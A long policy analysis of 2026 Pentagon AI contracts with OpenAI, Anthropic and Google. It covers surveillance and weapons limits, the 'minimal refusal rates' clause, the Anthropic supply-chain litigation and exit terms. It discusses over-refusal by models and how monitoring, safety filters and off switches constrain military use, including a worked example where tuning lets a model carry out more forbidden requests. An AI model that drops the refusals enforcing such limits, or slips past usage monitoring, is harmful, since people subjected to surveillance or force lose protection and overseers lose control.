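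The Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon for classified networks. The next day it published selected clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

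OpenAI listed three "red lines", or uses it would not allow, but the contract's clauses are less absolute. They begin by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow mostly depend on rules outside the contract.

| Stated limit | Published clause |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives. No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" |
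| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

The second clause doesn't stop the model from directing a weapon if no rule requires human control of that weapon. The clauses also cite the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can revise it.

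OpenAI answered that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the surveillance laws or the "department policy" that requires human control. Another clause might tie the contract to today's versions of all of them, but Tillipman points out that nobody can assess this without the full agreement.

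OpenAI relied more on practical controls. The model would run only on remote servers, not on a drone or other device where it might guide a weapon without a connection. OpenAI would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, its term for the safeguards around the model, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. These controls could well protect people better than any promise about use. However, OpenAI described them in its own words and quoted no contract language for them.

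### How much "all lawful purposes" permits

For weapons, the phrase excludes very little. According to *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, Congress has banned chemical and biological weapons and has sometimes restricted mines, but few other statutes limit which weapons the military may use, and none of these concerns AI.

Much more law governs surveillance, but it has often failed to prevent surveillance on a large scale. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which went on for a decade under one of the statutes OpenAI's clauses cite. The military also buys data that commercial brokers gather from phone apps and other sources. The executive branch has never published its legal reasoning that these purchases satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and no independent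 court has ruled on them.

OpenAI's own staff seem to have misjudged what was lawful. Someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale. She replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) contrasts her reply with a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described government agencies, including the Department of Defense, collecting such data. OpenAI and the Pentagon may therefore have understood the contract differently when they signed it. A reader with the text could at least find the phrase on which they disagreed.

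### The surveillance wording added in March

On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially purchased personal data. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reports that the earlier clauses had mentioned only "private information", which would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers. Nobody had formally signed the change when Axios reported it.

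Lawyers quickly found loopholes in the new wording. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover Americans whose data the government collects while looking for foreigners. Laperruque notes that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could still argue that it had not deliberately tracked any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds.

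Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tried reading the clause as an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer would. He wrote that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single question about who went to a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York might not count as either. He also noticed that the clause records what the department "understands" rather than simply prohibiting the conduct. Carson is not a neutral reader, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but anyone can check his points against the clause's wording.

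The same people also saw value in the change. Carson thought the language would restrict something that current law allows, if both sides acted in good faith. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock called it a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance, but said it did nothing about autonomous weapons. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the AI blogger thezvi, collects both opinions. They are largely compatible, because the clause would guide a department that wanted to comply, but a department that didn't could get around it in several ways.

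OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. It published no clause on this, and Carson doubted that one existed. The company's post said that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a follow-on modification to our contract". The difference could matter because the parties might sign a modification quietly. Laperruque asked whether intelligence staff on a joint task force could use the system or ask a colleague elsewhere in the department to run a search for them. The question is practical because Poulson, a journalist who tracks military contracts, has reported on a separate OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, which has long shared its chief with the NSA.

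Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept, "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract." Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told someone on X that she did not agree she was obliged to share contract language.

### How far publication caused the change

Publication of the first clauses may have prompted the amendment. The new wording appeared two days later and closed a gap that anyone could see in the first text, where "private information" might not include data sold openly. Readers could not have found this gap from a bare statement that OpenAI opposed mass surveillance.

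But Altman and the Pentagon were under several kinds of pressure. Tillipman attributes the amendment to a public backlash, including an open letter in support of Anthropic from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees and a boycott that helped push Anthropic's Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Much of that anger was about OpenAI taking the deal at all, so it would probably have arisen without the text. Purchased data had also been a sticking point in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, according to thezvi, so critics might have asked about it anyway. Altman himself asked the Pentagon to rework the contract, and later admitted that the rushed announcement "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon had good reason to keep OpenAI because it had just lost another supplier.

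Google's deal came two months later. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against it and that the company's leadership did not give way. The Information made some of the wording public, and it looks weaker than OpenAI's. CGTN (2026) quotes a clause in which the parties agree that the system isn't meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that nobody should use it that way. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. There is no sign that the parties changed the clause after it leaked.

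In Google's case, the text and a staff protest were not enough to change the contract. OpenAI also faced a customer boycott, and its chief executive wanted to repair the damage. Publication seems to have had more influence on which words changed in OpenAI's contract than on whether any changed.

### What the lawsuit brought out

Each of the prototype contracts that The Intercept obtained has a $200 million ceiling, which is the most the department could spend, and the actual commitment may be far smaller. The public award record for OpenAI's agreement, which HigherGov reproduces, shows $1,999,998 committed at the start, or 1% of the ceiling, and still about $2 million at the end of March 2026. It also shows that officials extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. The record contains none of the amended wording, although the parties had by then agreed to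 deploy OpenAI's models on classified networks.

The contract pages give more detail on what the companies do for the money. All four agreements include a provision for sharing information in both directions. The department could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on their models and on future trends, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI. These terms create an obvious conflict of interest, because a company that sells AI would advise its customer on how much AI to adopt, and a legislator could raise that objection from the text alone.

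The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their next models so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". This might be one of the more useful safety terms in the contracts, since a developer knows about its unreleased models before anyone else. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest in reporting the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence. She wanted independent assessments. Publishing the forecasts could reveal military weaknesses or trade secrets, but the department could disclose how many it had received and whether anyone independent had checked them.

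An amended OpenAI document dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. OpenAI had presented its engineers with security clearances as a safeguard. Under the contract, their job is to help government staff install and use the system. They might do both, but an engineer whose job is to make a deployment succeed could find it awkward to report that the customer is misusing the system.

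The most important passages remain hidden. Officials blacked out the descriptions of later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. They also removed all the text of a section headed "System Oversight" in the 27 February document. That section might contain the control over safeguards that OpenAI described in its post, or it might give the department the final decision. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but it had not yet received their contracts for classified networks, so the absence doesn't show that those companies have less oversight.

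OpenAI published the limits on use, and the lawsuit added details of the services, the money and the staff. OpenAI and the department could each choose what to leave out, and neither disclosed the terms on who controls the safeguards, even though OpenAI had centred its public defence on that control.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One unredacted clause did concern safeguards, and it caused an argument that outsiders still can't resolve. The clause is in P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's contract. It lists testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and the document defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

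The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the reporters had requested only final, signed contracts and that none of the documents they received was marked as a draft. When they asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether this document was final, the lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.

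The reporters then contacted OpenAI. Hours after the confirmation, the lawyer told them to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, suggested the document might be a draft and blamed the confusion on "stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised to explain how the mistake had happened, then stopped replying.

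Days later, the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the clause, but that the company had rejected it, had never agreed to such language, and had signed an agreement without it. The Pentagon said only that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The department does not appear to have released the correct version since.

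OpenAI's account is plausible. Drafts do get misfiled, and a flat denial would be risky if a court might later order the release of the real text. But the 6 February signature needs explaining, and the Pentagon's "active" would still be accurate if an earlier contract had contained the clause and a later one had replaced it. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about mission models, and officials blacked out everything beneath it. A judge with the right file might be able to settle the question quickly.

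Outsiders therefore need the text that both sides signed, along with every later amendment in numbered order. If OpenAI is right, a rejected draft and the final version were both labeled P00003, so the number alone could not distinguish them. A public list should give each amendment's date, its length and the document it replaces.

They also need a way to check that a released file is the one that was signed. On the day they sign, the department and the company could each post a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string (64 characters, for example) that a standard program computes from it. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, so the parties could post the hash even for a secret contract. If the two hashes matched, both parties would hold the same document. If a court later ordered the contract's release,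 a reporter could run the same program on the released file and compare the result with the posted hashes.

A redacted copy would have a different fingerprint from the original, so the parties would have to fingerprint each section separately. They would also need to add random characters to each section, or somebody could work out the text of a short one by trying likely wordings until one matched. Fingerprints can't reveal a side letter that nobody listed, so a named official would have to certify that the list was complete and face some consequence if it wasn't.

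### The safeguard terms that matter most

Whether a ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons works depends on what happens inside the system after delivery. Four kinds of terms largely determine that, and officials could publish them without revealing how the military fights.

| Term | Why it matters for safety | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the military gets a modified model | Tests of the public version may not apply to it | The missions and data behind the changes |
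| Who tested that version, and for what | Otherwise its faults may first appear during an operation | Test questions and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Who may change what the model refuses | Whoever holds this power can undo the other limits | Exact filter settings |
| Who monitors use, and whom they must tell about a breach | Nobody can enforce a limit without noticing a violation | Individual requests, locations and staff names |

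Modified models are already in use. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Anthropic had earlier built a special version of Claude for classified networks. OpenAI said in February that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training. These accounts are compatible, because a company can tune a model for military work and keep most of its safeguards.

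There is also a good reason to reduce refusals. The public version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept's reporters prioritise targets for airstrikes, and a model that refuses every request mentioning explosives would be useless to a bomb disposal team. But the phrase "minimal refusal rates" doesn't distinguish refusals the military should want to remove from those that enforce the contract's limits.

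In a made-up example, a model receives 1,000 requests, of which 950 are permitted and 50 would cross a red line. The original model refuses 95 of the permitted requests and 48 of the forbidden ones, a refusal rate of 14.3%. After tuning, it refuses 10 permitted requests and 20 forbidden ones, and the rate falls to 3%. The supplier has met its target, but the model now carries out 30 forbidden requests instead of two. A better clause would set one maximum rate for refusing permitted requests and another for accepting forbidden ones. An enemy would learn very little from the two figures if they were published.

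The contract should also name whoever tests the modified version. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians, and questions whether the department can get enough data about privately owned systems to do its own checks. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, the January memo treated testing and evaluation as a "blocker" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. If officials can waive the tests, outsiders need to know when they have done so. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but NIST has not announced whether CAISI examines military versions.

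Companies have accepted different terms on changing what their models refuse to do. Google agreed to change its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has kept complete control of its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). An outsider who saw only the two companies' statements opposing mass surveillance would think they offered similar protection.

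Even OpenAI's discretion may be weaker than it sounds. Suppose an officer asks the model to analyse purchased location data, and OpenAI's filter blocks the request even though the department's lawyers consider it lawful. The contract permits all lawful purposes but also gives OpenAI control of the filter, and the published clauses don't settle which term prevails. Tillipman (2026) suggests that control of the filter could restrict the military more than the explicit limits Anthropic wanted. According to thezvi, though, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that a company that had agreed to all lawful use could not legally build its filters to refuse lawful requests. Publishing the clause that sets the order of priority, if there is one, would let outsiders determine which view is correct for this contract.

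Altman's remarks to staff suggest that OpenAI would not push a disagreement very far. He told them that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped the government would accept OpenAI's safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them" because its models were good. That makes the safeguards depend on OpenAI's lead over its rivals, which may not last. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

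Monitoring is hardest to judge from outside. OpenAI says its set-up lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. But supplying the military doesn't guarantee that a company knows how its tools are used. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Anthropic's staff had been able to monitor requests on classified networks, according to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources. But thezvi did not know whether the contract guaranteed this access or the Pentagon merely allowed it, in which case a new official could end it with an email.

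Claude also reached military users through software from Palantir, a data analytics company, so some of the rules on its use may be in Palantir's agreement with Anthropic rather than in Anthropic's contract with the government. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's power to restrict use depends on how the government bought the system, the type of contract and the negotiated terms. In March, OpenAI had not disclosed which type of contract it had signed. The Intercept's documents later indicated that the classified deployment was arranged through an amendment to the prototype contract. Disclosure of safeguard terms should therefore include any intermediary's contract that can change them.

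The military has legitimate reasons to keep some details of these agreements secret. Bullock thought it made sense that a defence contractor could not publish its whole contract, and pointed out that Anthropic hadn't published its own. An enemy who knew which sites a model refused to help target could hide weapons there, and one who knew where OpenAI's engineers worked could attack them. But these dangers come from disclosing particular settings, places and missions. It is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from learning whether OpenAI or the Pentagon makes the final decision on a filter.

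### Whether suppliers should set military limits

Some people think this focus on suppliers' terms is a mistake, because elected governments should decide how an army fights. During the dispute, the Pentagon argued that its officials should handle national security under the law, without a private company dictating to them. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, also worried that private companies could make decisions in war that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

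A commentary in Lawfare considers the same dispute under a different president. If xAI refused to let the government use its models for civil rights enforcement, many of Anthropic's supporters would want the president to be able to drop xAI. The two red lines are also less obviously right than they first seem, because intelligence agencies may need AI to find real threats in public information, and autonomous weapons might reduce both civilian and military deaths. A company's executives have no special authority to settle such questions for a whole country.

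Critics reply that "any lawful use" gives the decision to the department's lawyers, whose reasoning is often secret, rather than to voters or their representatives. Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI when Google signed its deal in April, according to Axios. Thezvi adds that a company that declines certain work isn't giving the military orders, since the department can buy from somebody else.

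That last point applies better to ordinary goods than to frontier models, which very few companies can build. It also shows a weakness of limits set by suppliers, since a company that insists on stricter terms can lose the work to one that doesn't, and the use it objected to still goes ahead. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon it would do whatever the department wanted. By May the Pentagon had announced that several more large technology companies accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report that Currier (2026) reposted.

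Tillipman concludes, more convincingly, that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because a contract binds only its parties and they can rewrite it. But Congress would need to know what the current contracts permit before it could sensibly replace them. A committee could read the full text in confidence, though its members could not then explain to voters which clause was too weak. A public debate about a law would require public disclosure of at least the limits on use and the rule on who can switch off a safeguard.

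## Terms on suspension, amendment and exit

A limit on how a customer may use a model protects nobody if one side can abandon it or force the other to drop it. Whether that can happen depends partly on exit rights, which are each party's rights to suspend, end or refuse to renew the agreement, and the consequences of doing so.

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it supplied to an air force sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks at night. It needs a right to withdraw the model, or at least to make the air force stop using it. The air force needs a similar right in case it finds the fault first, and enough time to switch to something else. But either side can also use these rights to threaten the other. A developer could demand new limits on a model's use by threatening to switch it off during an operation, and a government could threaten to ruin a developer unless it removes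 a safeguard.

### The parts of an exit right

| Term | What it settles | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Which events let a party stop the service | A developer has to keep supplying a model it considers unsafe |
| Notice | How much warning the other side gets | Users lose the model in the middle of a task |
| Wind-down | Who keeps the system running during the change, and for how long | The customer rushes in a poorly tested replacement |
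| Access to old versions | Whether the customer may keep a version after a newer one appears | The customer must accept an update it hasn't tested |
| Remote control and updates | Whether the developer can alter or shut down a delivered model | Nobody knows who can stop it in an emergency |
| Power to amend | Whether one side alone can change the terms, including the developer's usage policy | A safeguard disappears without the other side's consent |
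| Penalties outside the contract | Whether a party must try the contract's own remedies before using other powers | The larger threat decides the negotiation |

Agreements probably don't often cover the last item, because a government can rarely promise not to use its legal powers. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, those powers mattered more than anything in the contract.

### What outsiders know about Anthropic's agreements

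No exit clause from Anthropic's agreements with the Pentagon appears to have become public. The best evidence of how the agreements worked is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed. Many of these facts come from sworn descriptions by Anthropic's staff, which the government chose not to contest, rather than from the text of the contracts.

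Claude reached the government by several routes. From March 2025, military users had a special version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms. The prototype contract of July 2025 ran for two years, and in August the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The exit terms could therefore be in at least three sets of documents, and ending the prototype contract might not have removed Claude from a contractor's software.

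| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The military's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Undisputed in court |
| Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or see the military's requests | Undisputed in court, from Anthropic's sworn statement |
| Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivery | The same |
| The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it | The same |
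| The department would have to phone Anthropic for permission to make an exception to a limit | A Pentagon official's account of one meeting |
| Notice period, grounds for termination, and duties during a wind-down | Nothing public |

According to the court's order, Claude Gov's monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. In thezvi's account, by contrast, Anthropic's staff could monitor requests and filters outside the model could refuse them. The court's version is more likely to be right. Anthropic had a reason to play down its control in court, but the government had a stronger reason to contradict it and produced no evidence.

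These facts helped Anthropic in court because a company that can't shut down a delivered model can't sabotage a military operation by doing so. But it also can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. In the ambulance example, Anthropic could only warn the air force and hope that somebody acted. A clause requiring the customer to stop using a model within a set time of such a warning would fill this gap, but outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's agreements had one.

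### How the dispute left the contract

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the department later extended this demand to every existing and future deployment, which would have amended agreements already in force. The old limits stayed in place while the two sides argued, which suggests the department couldn't amend the agreements alone.

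Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, arguing that it had never tested Claude for these uses and that the model wasn't reliable enough for them. The two sides traded drafts for weeks. According to the blogger thezvi, one Pentagon draft promised that the department would keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a loophole. The blogger thinks the department could decide that an off switch was not appropriate and do without one. The department could have a good military reason for that, since an enemy might learn to use the switch, but the clause would then protect very little.

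Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the two sides could have ended the arrangement in the ordinary way. Instead, on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new wording. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential to keep.

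Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. The government set the terms of the wind-down on social media, and outsiders can't tell whether those terms matched the contract.

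Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei a revised contract and told him, "I think we are very close here." The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended in early September. Vincent reported that the department would finish the change on its classified systems by October, so even an urgent exit seems to have taken longer than planned.

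The designation threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than the value of its contract. The prototype contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A well-drafted exit clause could have settled what happened to the $200 million, but it could have done little about the other losses.

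### Two rulings on new versions of a model

The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled on one of the designations, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or secretly subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description.

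The government's account of the danger had also changed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risks of updated models. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin answered the concern about updates by saying that the department tested each new version and decided when to install it.

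She also found that the department could have removed Claude through its ordinary buying powers, with Anthropic's help. The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they wouldn't work. His six letters to the committees contained no such discussion. Her ruling left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

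The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it. In April that court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government argued in September that Lin's ruling did not settle the matter because the two designations were separate actions.

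On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic had told the court it had no hidden way into Claude and no remote off switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

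Lin stressed that the department could refuse an update, while the majority in the other court stressed that it couldn't refuse updates forever, because a military that stayed on an old model would fall behind. Both are right. Testing also can't guarantee that a new version is free of unwanted behaviour, since some faults appear only in rare situations. But this problem exists with every supplier of frontier models, so replacing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't remove it.

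A contract could reduce the problem by giving the department the right to keep each version for, say, a year after its successor appears, and to receive a written list of changes in what the new version refuses to do. The department would then have time to test the successor and to look for another supplier if it disliked the changes. If these terms were public, outsiders could judge whether fears of sudden changes were realistic.

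The courts also disagreed about how much the government had to try before excluding a supplier. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could just stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. It also found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

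Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act covered deceptive and subversive conduct, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is a serious safety concern because a supplier that finds a new danger might hesitate to ask for a new limit.

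On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November.

### Two changes of access in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models within ninety minutes. No published agreement provided for this, but export controls apply whether or not a company has signed an agreement.

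The speed of the suspension is partly good news, because it means a developer can evidently withdraw a model within hours when it runs the model on servers it controls. It couldn't do this with the copies on military networks. But a sudden withdrawal can also do harm. Anthropic had been offering Mythos models to organisations that used them to find flaws in their own software, and a customer halfway through repairing a flaw might have had to finish without the model.

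Outsiders didn't know what would end the restriction either. ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards to end it. If that is right, official pressure made safeguards stronger in this case, whereas in February the Pentagon had used pressure to try to remove limits. Weakening the government's bargaining position would therefore not always make models safer. Knowing what officials had asked for would help legislators tell whether they were pressing for stronger safeguards or for the removal of limits.

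Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted. It agreed before the pre-release framework was complete, perhaps because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The earliest of the withheld White House messages clearing trusted partners dates from the day before OpenAI confirmed its limited release, though it may have concerned another developer.

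There may never have been a written agreement with OpenAI. If there was, the public would need to know when the restriction ended, who could extend it, and what would happen if OpenAI released the model early. Limiting a powerful model to a few defenders for three weeks is a reasonable precaution. Without an end date, the same arrangement lets officials decide indefinitely which companies may use the best tools, and companies that want access have a reason not to criticise those officials.

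### What earlier publication would have changed

Legislators would probably have gained the most. Anthropic's complaint describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time. If Congress had seen the exit terms in July 2025, a member could have asked how the military would cope if either side left, while there was still time to bring in a second supplier. In March, a member who had read the termination clause could have asked Hegseth why he hadn't used it, instead of relying on letters that didn't address it.

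Publication mattered less to the judges because a court can order the parties to produce a contract, in private if necessary. A clear exit clause might have strengthened Lin's finding that the department had milder options, but it probably wouldn't have changed the appeals ruling, because the majority didn't think Hegseth had to take the slower route.

Publication also wouldn't have corrected the department's mistake about remote access. The department ran the systems and was a party to the prototype contract, so it was already better placed than the public to know whether Anthropic could shut Claude down. The government of Congo was in a similar position with its mining agreement. But publication would have let outsiders challenge the claim in the first week of March, when officials were using it to justify the ban, instead of waiting for the court record.

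Published exit terms would have given investors and customers some information about the smaller risk, that of Anthropic losing the contract. They could have shown how much notice the Pentagon owed the company and what it would pay for unfinished work. But an investor who saw a long notice period in February might have badly underestimated Anthropic's exposure by assuming it was limited to one contract. After the designation, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about what it meant for them. Exit terms should come with a warning that the government has other powers.

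The effect on rival firms is harder to predict. Thezvi reported that OpenAI began negotiating a Pentagon deal on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday, and that OpenAI believed competition law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic. If the terms had been published, OpenAI could have seen what the department had accepted before, without private contact with a competitor, and asked for the same limits and notice. But a less careful rival could have used the published terms to offer the department an easier deal.

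Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If every supplier's terms had been public, Anthropic could have checked this claim. It would still have faced the designation, the presidential order and the threat of compulsion, none of which came from the contract.

The appeals ruling may make companies less willing to publish anything themselves. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Michael's memo had counted Anthropic's dealings with the press against the company. A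 company has less to fear if the government must routinely publish the terms, because nobody can accuse the company of using them for publicity.

### Bargaining and military dependence

Officials could object that publishing exit terms would weaken their bargaining position. If a published contract gives the military 180 days to replace a model, every supplier learns that the military thinks it needs 180 days. A supplier negotiating a renewal could wait until a month before expiry and then ask for twice the price. Developers have a similar worry, since if a company gave the Pentagon a year's notice, banks and hospitals would soon ask for the same.

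Both parties to an agreement already know its exit terms, so publishing them can't change the balance of power between the two. Publication affects their later negotiations with others, where it can help either side. A department that can show that three suppliers accepted a six-month wind-down is in a good position to demand one from a fourth. A buyer that would be helpless without one supplier would do better to keep a second model ready than to keep the terms secret, which only hides the problem.

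The worry about exposing dependence to an enemy is more serious, but a notice period reveals little. Officials revealed much more during the dispute, when one told reporters that disentangling the department from Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and Hegseth publicly announced the six-month transition. An enemy would learn far more from a schedule showing the week each command would lose its model, or which older system would replace it. Those details belong in a secret annex.

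Some grounds for suspension may also need partial secrecy. If an enemy knew that a supplier had to suspend a model within a day of receiving credible evidence of tampering, it could fabricate such evidence just before an attack. The parties to the contract could publish the ground and who makes the decision, while keeping secret how the decision-makers verify a report and what the military uses in the meantime.

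## What a disclosure rule should contain

A disclosure rule has to separate terms that can be public, such as a notice period, from terms that may need to stay secret, such as a schedule for replacing a model. The choice for each term depends mainly on whether an outsider can compare it with what the parties do, whether anyone could act on a breach, and what harm publication would cause.

### Scoring the terms

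The table answers each question with a number from 0 to 3.

- **Check:** 3 if public facts are enough, 2 if outsiders need one more published record (such as a list of tests), 1 if only an insider could tell, and 0 if nobody could.
- **Act:** 3 if a court or regulator could order a remedy, 2 if a legislature or large customer could apply pressure, 1 if only public criticism is available, and 0 if nothing is.
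- **Harm:** 0 if harm is unlikely, 1 if blacking out a few details would prevent most of it, 2 if it is serious but ends at some point, such as the model's release, and 3 if it is serious with no clear end.

The score is check plus act minus harm. The next column subtracts harm twice, for readers who worry more about secrecy. These numbers are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change most of them by a point.

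| Term | Check | Act | Harm | Score | Harm doubled | When to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties, dates and legal status | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | At signing |
| Definitions of "model", "release" and "incident" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | At signing |
| Minimum testing time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | At signing |
| Testers' right to publish and developer's right to edit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | At signing |
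| Incident duty | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | At signing |
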